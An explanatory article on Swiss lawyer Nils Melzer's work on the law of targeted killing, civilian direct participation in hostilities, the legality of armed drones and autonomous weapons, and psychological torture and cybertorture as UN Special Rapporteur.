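# Nils Melzer on targeted killing, drones, autonomous weapons and cybertorture

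## Melzer's career and his rules for targeted killing, to 2010

Nils Melzer is a Swiss international lawyer who studies whom a state may lawfully kill, what weapons it may use, and how it may treat people in its power. He became known as a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that aids victims of war and promotes the law that protects them. In 2004 he took charge of a long expert process there on civilians who join in the fighting, and in 2008 he published *Targeted Killing in International Law*, a treatise of more than 500 pages. By 2013 he held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy. He later became a professor in Glasgow, and from 2016 to 2022 he was the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, an independent expert who reports on torture around the world. His rules for targeted killing date from his years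 at the ICRC. The 2008 book gives his own views, but he wrote the 2009 guidance on civilian fighters in the ICRC's name.

### Two bodies of law

A state that plans to kill a particular person must consider two bodies of international law. Human rights law limits what states may do to people at all times, and it protects the right to life. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies only in armed conflict. Under human rights law, a police officer may shoot to kill only when nothing else will stop a threat to someone's life, while humanitarian law, on the usual reading, allows a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep.

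Melzer distinguishes two kinds of state force, each with its own rules. Conduct-of-hostilities rules cover attacks on the enemy in an armed conflict. Law enforcement rules, which he builds from both human rights law and humanitarian law, cover every other use of force by a state. They apply even during a war, because armies at war also run checkpoints, guard prisoners and disperse crowds, and humanitarian law itself forbids murder in those settings.

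Three principles govern attacks in hostilities. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if they discover a mistake. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Outside hostilities, proportionality also takes account of harm to the target. None of the three principles limits how much violence an attacker may use against an enemy fighter, and Melzer's most disputed claim concerns that gap.

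### Five elements and two tests

Melzer's definition of targeted killing has five elements and is neutral on legality. The killer must use lethal force, by any means from a missile to a sniper's bullet or a poisoned drink. The killer must act with intent, premeditation and deliberation, which excludes a soldier who fires back in an ambush. The victim must be individually selected, so shelling an enemy trench does not qualify. The victim must also be outside the killers' physical custody, since shooting a prisoner is an execution. The act must be attributable to a subject of international law, usually a state, though an organised armed group can qualify.

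His central claim in the book, according to the publisher's summary in Opinio Juris' *Melzer, Targeted Killing in International Law*, is that law enforcement rules govern a targeted killing unless the victim is a legitimate military target. A government that wants to use the looser wartime standard must therefore show both that an armed conflict exists and that this person is a lawful target in it, and calling the operation "counter-terrorism" is not enough.

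Melzer (2013), in *Human Rights Implications of the Usage of Drones and Unmanned Robots*, a study for the European Parliament, restated both tests as short lists of cumulative conditions. Outside hostilities, a state may kill only if:

1. it aims to prevent an unlawful threat to human life;
2. the killing is strictly necessary for that purpose;
3. it has planned, prepared and conducted the operation so as to keep lethal force to the minimum; and
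4. its national law regulates such operations in line with international law.

Punishment never qualifies as a purpose. Strict necessity means that the state has no realistic prospect of capturing the person or stopping the threat without killing, and that killing can realistically be expected to stop the threat. If other members of a cell would carry out a bombing anyway, killing one planner is arbitrary. Lawyers usually add that the threat must be imminent. Because terrorist attacks come without warning, Melzer accepts either that an attack is about to happen or that the present moment is probably the last opportunity to prevent one. In both cases the threat must already exist, and suspicion is not enough.

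The European Court of Human Rights applied standards of this kind in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), after British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar. The soldiers believed, honestly but wrongly, that the three could set off a car bomb at any moment. The court did not fault the soldiers for acting on that belief, but it found a violation in how the authorities had planned the operation. They had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border, and had presented guesses to the soldiers as facts. Melzer treats the case as the classic example of a failure to meet the third condition.

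In hostilities the list is different:

1. the attacker must aim at a legitimate military target;
2. the attacker must plan and conduct the operation so as to avoid mistaken targeting and incidental harm to protected people and objects;
3. the attacker must stop if the target falls *hors de combat* (out of the fight through wounds, sickness, capture or surrender), or if excessive incidental harm becomes likely;
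4. the attacker must not use prohibited weapons; and
5. the force must not exceed what a legitimate military purpose actually requires in the circumstances.

Few lawyers would dispute the first four. The fifth, which no treaty article states in those words, makes Melzer's wartime test stricter than the traditional account. According to the publisher's summary on Opinio Juris, targeted killing, as a form of "surgical" warfare, calls for a "microscopic" interpretation of the rules. A state that picks out one person and chooses when to strike can weigh that death individually, which nobody can do for each death in a battle between divisions.

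Reviewers immediately noticed how far this departed from the textbooks. A 2009 review in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, *Nils Melzer, Targeted Killing in International Law*, cited Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, for the view that members of armed forces can escape further attack only by surrendering. The reviewer added that the major treatises seem to regard it as obvious that an attacker may target any military objective.

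### Who is a target: the 2009 Guidance

The first wartime condition depends on when civilians lose their protection from attack. They keep it "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but no treaty defines that phrase. The phrase became more important as wars moved into cities, armies hired contractors, and fighters stopped wearing uniforms.

The ICRC and the TMC Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, held five meetings on the problem between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 military, government, academic and NGO lawyers. The result was the text by Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The ICRC's president wrote in the foreword that the positions were the ICRC's alone and that the text could not bind anyone. An act counts as direct participation only if it meets three criteria together:

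- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. The harm need not actually occur.
- **Direct causation.** The act must be likely to cause that harm in one causal step, or must be an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act must be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. This concerns the objective purpose of the act; private motives are generally irrelevant.

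Whether someone takes a direct part in hostilities depends mostly on causation. Food, money and weapons may be indispensable to an army, but supplying them only builds its capacity to do harm. If that counted as direct participation, much of the civilian population would be open to attack. Conversely, one lookout among several at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Melzer uses a drone attack to explain the "integral part" clause. The people who fly the aircraft, mark the target, control the missile, relay the orders and command the operation all participate directly, although few of them cause the harm on their own.

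His example of a civilian ammunition driver shows how the criteria fit together. The driver delivers shells to a gun position that is firing at the front. The likely harm is obvious, and the delivery helps one side against the other. Driving a truck kills nobody by itself, but this trip is part of ongoing combat, so it also meets the causation test. The enemy may therefore attack the driver, including on the way there and back, because deployment and return are part of the act.

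Now suppose the same driver takes the same shells from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the war zone. The shells may end up killing just as many people, but the trip is too remote from any particular military operation to meet the causation requirement, so the driver keeps civilian protection. The truck remains a military objective. An attacker may therefore lawfully destroy it even if the driver will probably die, but must count that death as civilian harm when judging proportionality.

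A civilian who fights on Monday and farms on Tuesday regains protection from attack on Tuesday. Lawyers call this the "revolving door", and Melzer defends it as "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law, because past attacks do not reliably predict future ones. He does not extend it to members of organised armed groups who have what he calls a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. They stop being civilians, and the enemy may attack them at any time, including at home, until they give up the role. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers do not have such a function unless they also fight. So the front-line driver who makes regular deliveries as a standing member of a rebel force may be attacked even when asleep, but the factory-to-port driver may not, however many trips he makes. In case of doubt, attackers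 must presume that a person is protected.

### Force no greater than necessary

Section IX of the Guidance takes up the fifth condition from the book. Its premise is that a person's loss of protection from attack does not give the enemy a right to kill them without further thought. Melzer argues from the principles of military necessity and humanity as armies define them. Under the British military manual, military necessity permits only the degree and kind of force required to make the enemy submit with minimum loss of life and resources, and humanity forbids suffering, injury or destruction that no legitimate military purpose requires. Melzer concludes that together these principles limit an attacker to what is actually necessary, even where the treaties do not forbid more.

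The rule matters in practice where soldiers act more like police, above all on territory their own side controls. It is unlikely to add anything in a clash between large, well-equipped forces. Melzer gives the example of a rebel commander who visits relatives in a government-controlled area without his weapons or uniform. The commander remains a lawful target, but if government forces can arrest him without extra risk to themselves or to civilians, killing him may not be necessary. Melzer expressly denies that this creates a duty to capture regardless of the circumstances. Soldiers need not take additional risks to capture an armed enemy alive.

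The experts at the meetings disagreed over this section. Melzer records that one group thought lethal force permissible only where capture was impossible, while another insisted that the law of war contains no duty to capture instead of killing. He also reports that nobody argued that soldiers must accept greater risks to save an enemy's life, or that they may kill where there is manifestly no military need. If that is accurate, the practical disagreement was narrower than the later polemics suggest, and much of it was about whether these limits are legal rules or just good sense.

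### The military lawyers' objections

Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer who took part throughout, recounts in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that he and other experts withdrew their names after reading the final draft, and that the ICRC then took the unusual step of publishing the guidance without naming any participants. He praises much of the work but thinks it gives too much weight to humanity and too little to military necessity. The abstract of *ICRC Guidance on Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) calls the process contentious and says it reached no consensus.

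In 2010 the *New York University Journal of International Law and Politics* printed four critiques and a reply by Melzer.

Kenneth Watkin, a Canadian general and military lawyer, criticized the concept of continuous combat function. An enemy may attack an army cook at any time because the cook is a member of the armed forces, while a rebel group's cook, or its full-time bomb smuggler, counts as a civilian. Watkin wanted membership of armed groups to include such support roles. Melzer answers that people in these roles should be compared with the civilian contractors who feed and supply a regular army, and who also keep their protection. This is a fair answer, but it still leaves the uniformed cook worse off than the rebel one. The imbalance arises because states formally enlist their soldiers and rebel groups mostly do not.

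Schmitt challenged the three criteria, arguing that the harm test should also cover acts that strengthen one's own side and that "one causal step" was too narrow. His best example is the person who assembles improvised bombs. Under the Guidance, assembling and storing such a bomb in a workshop is indirect participation, while planting it is direct. Melzer replied that a looser causal test would expose munitions workers and many other civilians to attack. His position is weaker on bomb-makers than on factory workers, because he had himself recorded that the experts were divided on whether making such devices could in some circumstances count as preparation for a specific attack.

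William Boothby, a Royal Air Force lawyer, objected to the "revolving door", by which a civilian who plants bombs every week regains immunity from attack between bombs. Melzer's position fits the wording better, since "for such time as" has to mean something. He also points out that troops can seldom tell a habitual bomber between attacks from a neighbour who has never touched a weapon.

The harshest critique came from W. Hays Parks, who had spent decades working on the law of war at the US Defense Department. He subtitled his article on Section IX "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". Parks argued that the experts had met to define direct participation, not to regulate force against people who are already lawful targets, and that Section IX applied police standards on the battlefield. Melzer replied that he had derived the section from military necessity and humanity, not from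 human rights law, and that it contains no police-style sequence of escalating force. The text of the Guidance supports both of Melzer's points.

Melzer could not show that states had agreed to this limit on force against enemy fighters. Critics who follow Parks argue that states already balanced necessity and humanity when they wrote the specific rules, so lawyers may not apply the two principles again to make those rules stricter. The manuals' wording, "only that degree and kind of force", supports Melzer, but no treaty provision or settled practice sets as clear a limit for enemy fighters.

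### The Israeli ruling of 2006

Melzer could cite a December 2006 decision by the Israeli Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel had challenged the government's policy of targeted killings. The judges required each killing to meet certain conditions, rather than banning or approving the policy as a whole. One condition, which Melzer quotes at length, is that the army may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities "if a less harmful means can be employed". Arrest, investigation and trial come first where they are feasible, but they are not required where they would put soldiers' lives at too great a risk, or where an arrest would endanger nearby civilians more than the killing would. The judges thought arrest especially practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the ground.

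This would lead to the same result as Section IX in most cases, but it is weaker legal authority for Section IX than it looks. The judges classed members of the Palestinian armed groups as civilians, so they were speaking about civilians, whereas Melzer applies his limit to all lawful targets, including fighters. They also relied on the proportionality principle of Israel's domestic law, which binds no other country.

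The court was more permissive than the Guidance on timing. It held that someone who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of attacks loses immunity for the whole chain, including the periods of rest between attacks. Melzer rejects that reasoning for civilians, although the concept of continuous combat function leads to much the same result for members of armed groups.

### What states have accepted

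The three criteria have been more widely accepted than Section IX. According to *Facilitating civilian involvement in military activities*, a later article on civilians in war, the ICRC's definition is the most broadly accepted one, but some states take a wider view of what conduct counts as direct participation in hostilities and how long civilians lose protection.

The United States disagrees most clearly with the Guidance. Krebsbach (2017), a US Army major, compares the Guidance with the Defense Department's Law of War Manual in *Totality of the Circumstances*, sides with the Manual, and thinks the ICRC gives humanity too much weight. Under the Manual, commanders weigh a range of factors instead of applying a cumulative three-part test, and civilians who persistently take part in hostilities do not regain protection from attack between acts.

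American policy on capture has been closer to Melzer's position than American law has. In a 2012 speech, John Brennan, President Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, set out standards for US drone strikes. As Melzer summarises them, a strike was allowed only if capture was impossible or involved unacceptable risks to US forces or civilians. A government can adopt such a standard as policy and drop it later, so the speech is poor evidence that the US thinks the law requires it.

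Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, argued on Lawfare, a national security law site, that the law forbids killing an enemy fighter when doing so is manifestly unnecessary, for instance when capture would be just as effective and would not endanger the attackers. His reasoning differs from Melzer's. In another post there, he traced the rule to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 and to Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which bans methods of warfare that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and maintained that the states negotiating the Protocol understood the words that way. If he is right about the drafting history, the fifth condition has the treaty basis that Parks said it lacked. Other military law scholars dispute his reading.

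In 2013, after the exchange, Melzer wrote that humanitarian law contains neither an express right to kill nor a general obligation to capture. He conceded that the limit would rarely matter for drone strikes as states then conducted them, since any attempt at capture would almost certainly have been dangerous. But he warned that the impossibility of capture does not turn a protected civilian into a lawful target.

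Some governments have since relied on a different argument, invoking the UN Charter's right of self-defence directly against individuals. *Article 51 Self Defence Against Individuals* describes this practice and discusses the 2015 British drone strike on Reyaad Khan, who planned attacks for Islamic State, and the 2020 American strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. On Melzer's account, self-defence may excuse a violation of another country's territory, but the state must still justify the killing with respect to the person it kills, under one of his two tests.

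## Armed drones and autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2014

Melzer's two tests for a lawful killing apply to any weapon. His 2013 study for the European Parliament, published with a disclaimer that the opinions were his own, also examined what difference drones and robots make. In his view, a remotely piloted drone changes almost nothing in the law, but a drone that chose its own targets would be illegal given the technology of the time.

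Melzer sorts armed robots by how much control a person keeps over each attack. A "human-in-the-loop" system may navigate and detect targets by itself, but it cannot attack until an operator orders it to. All armed drones then in service worked this way. A "human-on-the-loop" system can carry out a whole attack by itself while a person watches and can override it. A "human-out-of-the-loop" system searches for, selects and attacks targets without real-time human control. Melzer calls such a system "automated" if it can do this only in a restricted, predefined setting, and "fully autonomous" if it can also do it in an open and unpredictable one.

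Melzer's figures for drone use were estimates from 2012 and 2013, and he warned that some were uncertain. The US Defense Department had some 7,000 drones, and about 50 states owned drones or were trying to get them. The CIA had carried out around 350 strikes in Pakistan since 2004, killing between 2,000 and 3,000 people. Estimates of the civilian share of those deaths ranged from 20% to 90%. The CIA believed it had killed more than 600 militants since May 2010 without a single civilian death. Melzer blamed the counting method, because US officials reportedly treated every man of fighting age near a target as a combatant unless intelligence gathered after the strike proved otherwise.

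### Why drones are not unlawful as such

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state, before it adopts a new weapon, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. In this weapons review, the state considers whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully in the conditions it was designed for. The law of targeting governs whether a particular use is lawful.

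Melzer finds that remotely piloted drones are not unlawful in themselves. No treaty bans them, though treaties do ban some of the things they might carry. For example, a hummingbird-sized drone with a poisoned needle would be illegal because of the poison. Drones are not inherently indiscriminate, because an operator can direct them at a specific target and limit the effects. Melzer also sees no reason to think that they cause unnecessary suffering. They cannot take prisoners, but the law has never prohibited surprise attacks or weapons that cannot accept a surrender. When a drone kills the wrong people, he blames the planners and operators.

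### A strike in war and a strike outside it

A drone crew that follows a rebel commander for several days in a civil war has time to check who is with him, so Melzer expects far more care from it than from soldiers under fire. The commander is a lawful target, but if the crew still cannot identify two men who are with him, it must count them as civilians. It may attack if their expected deaths would not be excessive, and a capable commander justifies more incidental harm than an ordinary fighter does. If the strike leaves the commander badly wounded and no longer fighting, the crew must stop, even if nobody can reach him to capture him. Firing again at him, or at neighbours who come to help, would be a war crime. Melzer made this criticism of the "follow-up strikes" that the United States was reportedly carrying out.

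If the farmhouse were in a country at peace, and the target were not a commander but a man whom intelligence officers suspect of organising bombings abroad, his rank in an organisation would no longer make him a target. The attacking state would have to meet every condition for killing outside hostilities, starting with an existing threat to life. The danger to his two companions would also count more heavily against a strike. In the Moscow theatre siege case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of a gas that killed 125 hostages, but it stressed that the gas had left them a high chance of survival, and it contrasted the gas with bombs and missiles. Melzer allows that a state might lawfully attack despite the near-certain death of bystanders in an extreme case, such as by shooting down a hijacked airliner in an attack like those of 11 September 2001. A strike on a suspect and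 two unidentified men would almost certainly fail his test.

"Signature strikes", which are attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour or contacts resemble those of militants, fail the tests for both settings because neither allows a state to kill on mere suspicion. Melzer called the standards in Brennan's 2012 speech "exemplary" for wartime strikes, provided the government followed them. He considered them too loose outside hostilities, because being an al-Qaeda "operative" does not by itself make someone an imminent threat.

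It is less clear whether the suspect's family could take the case to a human rights court. Most human rights treaties protect only people within a state's "jurisdiction", which usually means the state controls the territory or has the person in custody. In *Bankovic*, the European Court held that people whom NATO bombed in a Belgrade television station were outside the jurisdiction of the attacking states. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights decided the opposite in *Alejandre*, after Cuban military aircraft shot down two small private planes over international waters. Melzer suggests that killing a selected individual is more likely to create jurisdiction than a large bombardment, but admits that no authority has settled the point. He adds that the ban on arbitrary killing is also customary law, which binds every state everywhere, so a strike can be illegal even if no court can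 hear the complaint.

### The case against drones without operators

In 2013 no drone could reliably distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions against mistakes or judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. Melzer concluded that a drone in fully autonomous mode would be an indiscriminate weapon, which existing law already prohibits. He argued that even in an attack on a large military formation in a desert or at sea, with no civilians nearby, the drone could not recognise medics, chaplains, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. He therefore thought lawful force by drone would need a human controller "for the foreseeable future". Boothby, the Royal Air Force lawyer who had criticised the Guidance, thought autonomous attacks might be lawful in some narrow circumstances.

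He doubted that a supervisor with a veto would be enough. His example is C-RAM, an American gun system that detects and shoots down incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds. A person supervises it in theory, but it has only seconds to respond, so in practice it works only in fully automatic mode. Someone who has a few seconds to overrule a machine, and cannot review the data behind its choice, does not really control the attack. The British defence ministry accepted this and argued that the damage from leaving C-RAM's automatic mode off justified any collateral damage expected from using it.

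Melzer warned that this speed might harm civilians, but he did not call C-RAM unlawful. His argument leaves unclear how long before an attack a human can assess its proportionality. He says a human operator must make that assessment even for attacks on military equipment, but the British assessment comes before the attack and covers the use of the system in general. If that is enough for C-RAM, a commander could perhaps make a similar judgement before releasing an autonomous drone over an empty stretch of sea.

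Melzer expected fully autonomous systems to be several decades away, but armed forces already use weapons that find and attack targets on their own. In that forecast, he did not distinguish drones that attack without an operator from drones that can judge whether they should attack, which are much harder to build.

### Who answers for a robot's acts

Under international law, a state can plead *force majeure* when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. A state might try to use this defence to avoid responsibility when a robot does something nobody foresaw, but it cannot do so if its own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk.

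Melzer rejects a defence of *force majeure* wherever the malfunction was reasonably foreseeable from the system's design and known limits. He thinks the defence might succeed if an outsider hacked the weapon. He leaves open the harder case of a hidden software fault, where the cause normally has to be external to the state but the state chose and operated the software. He also points out that *force majeure* never excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot depart from it. He thinks these norms arguably include the ban on attacking civilians. If so, the defence would fail when a robot attacks civilians, which is the case that made people worry about the defence. Even if the defence succeeded, the state might still owe compensation.

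Criminal guilt is different, because a court must find a person at fault. Melzer accepts that there may sometimes be no such person, as with any malfunctioning machine, but he still holds the state responsible for the weapon. Sweden took the same view of state responsibility at a UN meeting in Geneva in May 2014, according to Boulanin and Grip in *Humanitarian arms control*, while Germany still considered it contentious who should answer for the machine. Thilo Marauhn, a German law professor, argued there that responsibility arises when a person launches the attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who wanted a ban, replied that the launch is no longer the final decision if the machine chooses the target later.

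Melzer would require an independent and effective investigation after every targeted killing, unless the target was undisputedly lawful and nothing else about the attack raised doubts. Existing treaties do not expressly require states to record every casualty, but he finds it persuasive that humanitarian and human rights law together create such a duty for civilian deaths, since a state can hardly investigate deaths it has not counted. States owe reparation to victims of their unlawful strikes, including money for losses that can be valued. A state that knowingly supplies targeting intelligence for another state's unlawful strikes also breaks international law.

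### What he recommended and what the Parliament asked for

Melzer advised the European Union to start by adopting a policy of transparency about its own and its members' drones, with oversight independent of the executive. At the same time, it should bring governments together to agree on the law for existing drones and on legal or ethical limits for more autonomous ones. This could lead to a binding treaty or a non-binding code of conduct restricting certain systems.

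The Parliament went further in its February 2014 resolution on armed drones, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. By Melzer's reasoning, using such drones was already illegal, but only because they were not good enough, whereas a ban would still apply however much they improved.

### The Geneva meeting of May 2014

The intergovernmental talks he had recommended began a year later under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. Supporters of a ban liked the precedent of its 1995 protocol, which outlawed blinding lasers before they came into use. But the CCW's members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. Some participants also thought a disarmament treaty was too narrow a setting for questions about the right to life, and wanted UN human rights bodies involved.

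More than 80 governments attended the first meeting of experts, from 13 to 16 May 2014. Melzer, by then at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, spoke twice. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists his first talk as "Principle of humanity and Martens Clause". *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014) has the most detailed summary of his remarks. The summary is a paraphrase by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted autonomous weapons banned.

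By her account, Melzer warned delegates not to let *The Terminator* shape their thinking. He said that autonomous weapons are not inherently illegal, that any weapon can be used unlawfully, and that existing law is "adequate" to regulate them. He proposed that governments draw up guidance for weapons reviews and seek agreement on ethical limits. In his second talk, he rejected the argument that these weapons would make wars more likely. He said that states must settle disputes peacefully whatever weapons they own, and that political leaders are unlikely to let a machine decide to go to war. States do have that duty, but it does not show that governments will be as cautious when their own soldiers face less danger.

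Wareham also reports him as saying that autonomous weapons could avoid abuses that people commit out of emotion. In *Law and morality*, her campaign colleague Acheson (2014) credits almost the same words to Matthew Waxman, an American law professor on the same panel, so it is uncertain how far Melzer himself made the point. Marco Sassòli, the panel's third member, certainly made a similar argument, saying, for example, that a computer will not commit rape.

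*Meaningful deliberation* (Acheson 2014) collects the replies to the claim about emotion. Heather Roff of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control pointed out that rape in war has often been an instrument of state policy. Human Rights Watch had argued that a robot might be more likely than a soldier to carry out an illegal order because it has no conscience. The claim is thus strongest for armies that want to obey the law but have trouble with individual soldiers, since a weapon's lack of emotion would not stop a government from programming it to commit crimes.

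### Does the Martens Clause bind?

The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, leaves people under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers a situation. Melzer told the meeting that the clause is not a binding rule, and that public conscience is a valid ethical consideration but not a legal limit. The United States took a similar view, saying the clause merely confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Its delegates argued that the law would otherwise change whenever public opinion changed.

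The ICRC, Melzer's former employer, disagreed with him. It recalled that the International Court of Justice had described the clause as an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, and treated it as customary law. Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, speaking in a personal capacity, said autonomous weapons were exactly the kind of case the clause was designed for. In his 2013 report to the UN, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, he called the clause a longstanding and binding rule.

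In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014), Bonnie Docherty tried to show how the clause would apply. She argued that humanity requires compassion, which a machine cannot have, and that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines shocks many people's conscience. According to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, a poll of 1,000 Americans found 55% opposed to autonomous weapons, with stronger opposition among people connected to the military. The poll is weak support for a worldwide legal prohibition because the majority was modest and all the respondents were American.

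Docherty also cited the ban on blinding lasers, which she said owed much to concern about the Martens Clause. The precedent supports both sides, because it shows that such concern can lead governments to act, but they acted by writing a new protocol, which suggests that they did not think the clause had already settled the matter. The ICRC's reply to Melzer is stronger on whether the clause is binding than on whether it can outlaw a weapon by itself.

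### Are weapons reviews enough?

Melzer's confidence in existing law depends heavily on weapons reviews, because a state uses them to find out that a machine cannot comply. The ICRC objected that the legal panel had relied on many assumptions and unknowns. A reviewer has to predict what a weapon will do, and it is unclear how anyone could test a system that behaves unpredictably. Docherty added that many states carry out no reviews and that few, if any, publish them. She also rejected the idea that autonomous weapons might be safe in narrow circumstances, because an army that owned them would be tempted to use them more widely in an emergency. She argued that proportionality has to be judged at the time of attack, when no human would be involved. Melzer's discussion of C-RAM had left this question of timing open.

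The kind of guidance Melzer proposed could make methods more consistent, and publication would reduce secrecy, but neither would make an unpredictable machine testable. On Melzer's premises, though, a state has no basis for approving a weapon unless it can show that the weapon will discriminate between civilians and military targets. The ICRC's objection could therefore support a strict review as much as a ban.

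### Where the need for a human comes from

In 2013 Melzer called fully autonomous drones illegal, and in 2014 he said that autonomous weapons are not inherently illegal. These positions are consistent if the 2013 judgement was about the machines of that time. He had written that it would hold "without a veritable quantum leap" in technology, which implies that a sufficiently capable machine could be legal. In both years he argued that a human was needed because of what machines could not do.

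Thomas Nash, the director of Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, argued from principle instead. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* (Nash, 2014), he argued that the principles of humanity can be read to require people to reason morally about each individual attack. He called this "meaningful human control" and wanted a new treaty to make it explicit. Heyns likewise objected that letting an algorithm determine whether a person lives or dies violates human dignity. If a machine proved better than trained soldiers at sparing civilians and recognising surrender, Melzer's legal objection would disappear, but those of Nash and Heyns would remain. Melzer left room for an ethical limit in both years, but it would become law only if states agreed to it.

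His proposals became more modest. In 2013 he recommended work towards a treaty or code of conduct, but Wareham's summary of his 2014 talks mentions only guidance and a search for ethical consensus.

His view of the Martens Clause is harder to reconcile with his earlier work. In the 2009 Guidance he used the principle of humanity, together with military necessity, to limit force against enemy fighters more strictly than the treaties do. In 2013 he relied on "elementary considerations of humanity" to argue that the ban on murder binds every state. He could answer that humanity limits how much force people use, not whether a person or a machine selects the target, but he would still need to explain why an unwritten principle that restricts a soldier's use of force cannot also require that a human decide to fire.

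## Psychological torture and cybertorture, 2016 to 2022

Melzer took up the unpaid post of UN Special Rapporteur on torture in November 2016. He wrote to governments about individual cases, visited prisons, and presented reports that gave his own conclusions and were not binding on states. In 2017 he argued that officials can commit torture in the street as well as in a cell. By 2020 he was asking whether a government can commit torture through a computer network, against someone its agents never meet.

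### The treaty definition and the question of custody

Article 1 of the 1984 Convention against Torture sets out what counts as torture:

1. the act causes severe pain or suffering, physical or mental;
2. someone inflicts that suffering intentionally;
3. they do so for a purpose such as extracting information, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or for a reason based on discrimination;
4. a public official inflicts the suffering, instigates it, or consents or acquiesces in it; and
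5. the suffering does not arise only from lawful sanctions.

Abuse that falls short of torture may still be "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", of which torture is the aggravated form. International law forbids both without exception.

Article 1 does not mention custody. In his 2017 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Melzer argued that torture requires powerlessness, a broader condition in which the victim is under the perpetrator's "direct physical or equivalent control" and can no longer resist or escape. He took the requirement from earlier rapporteurs and the Convention's drafting history, since the listed purposes all imply a victim who is in someone else's power.

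The requirement separates police brutality from torture. Officers who use more force than they need against a rioter commit cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Once they have overpowered him, hurting him deliberately for a purpose is torture, wherever it happens. Melzer's example is *Corumbiara v. Brazil*, in which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that police had used excessive force against a group of workers, injuring more than fifty. It classed the beatings and humiliation that followed as torture because the police had by then gained full control of the situation.

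The word "equivalent" allows for control at a distance. In the same report, Melzer listed stun belts among weapons that are cruel by design. An operator can shock the wearer by remote control, which Melzer described as complete subjugation "irrespective of physical distance". He later used the belt as his main example of powerlessness without physical custody. The belt is a limited precedent for online abuse because someone has to fasten it on the victim first.

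Melzer also extended the idea of weapons reviews from war to policing. He argued that the ban on torture itself obliges every state, whatever treaties it has signed, to review new police equipment, including remotely controlled and "increasingly autonomous" systems. Reviewers would have to consider mental and emotional suffering as well as physical injury.

### The 2020 definition

Melzer gives his fullest account of psychological torture in his 2020 UN Human Rights Council report, *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*. He wrote it because many officials still treated mental torture as "torture light", and because some states had defined mental torture too narrowly, requiring physical pain, a threat of death or profound mental disruption.

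Melzer defines psychological torture as all methods, techniques and circumstances intended or designed to purposefully inflict severe mental suffering "without using the conduit or effect of severe physical pain or suffering". This is narrower than everyday usage. Waterboarding leaves no marks, and a guard can impose a stress position by threats alone, but both cause severe physical pain, so he classes them as physical torture. The two categories have the same legal consequences, and he separates them only to show that the ban on torture covers methods that do not use physical pain.

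He then interprets the elements of Article 1 for cases of this kind.

**Severity** depends on the victim and the circumstances, including age, health, how long the abuse lasts and what else is happening. A threat of a night in detention, combined with verbal abuse, may be severe enough to coerce a child but have no effect on a hardened offender. Mere discomfort is not severe enough. Melzer adds that torture differs from lesser ill-treatment in its purpose, its intention and the victim's powerlessness, not in the intensity of the pain. This is disputable because the European Court of Human Rights, as he noted in 2017, describes torture as causing "very serious and cruel suffering", which makes intensity part of the test.

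**Intention** requires only that severe suffering was a reasonably foreseeable result of what the perpetrator purposefully did, not that the perpetrator wished to cause it. Melzer excludes "purely negligent conduct", but in his conclusions he says that a perpetrator who "should have known" also acts intentionally. Lawyers normally use those words for negligence, so he leaves the lower limit of intention unclear.

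**Purpose** is easy to prove because the treaty's list of purposes is broad. Claiming to help the victim is no defence, and Melzer thinks forced "re-education" and "conversion therapy" may well be torture if the other elements are present.

**Powerlessness** can come from custody, incapacitating drugs, the loss of legal capacity, serious and immediate threats, or a violent partner's control at home. Melzer writes that group bullying, cyberbullying and state-sponsored persecution can also cause it, "depending on the circumstances", if they leave the victim no effective way to resist or escape.

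**Lawful sanctions** must comply with international as well as domestic law, which rules out prolonged solitary confinement, and they must have a limit. A court may fine a witness who refuses to testify, or jail her for a fixed term, but Melzer considers it psychological torture to hold her indefinitely, with mounting fines, until she agrees to testify. He made this argument to the US government in 2019 on behalf of Chelsea Manning, the former soldier who leaked documents to WikiLeaks.

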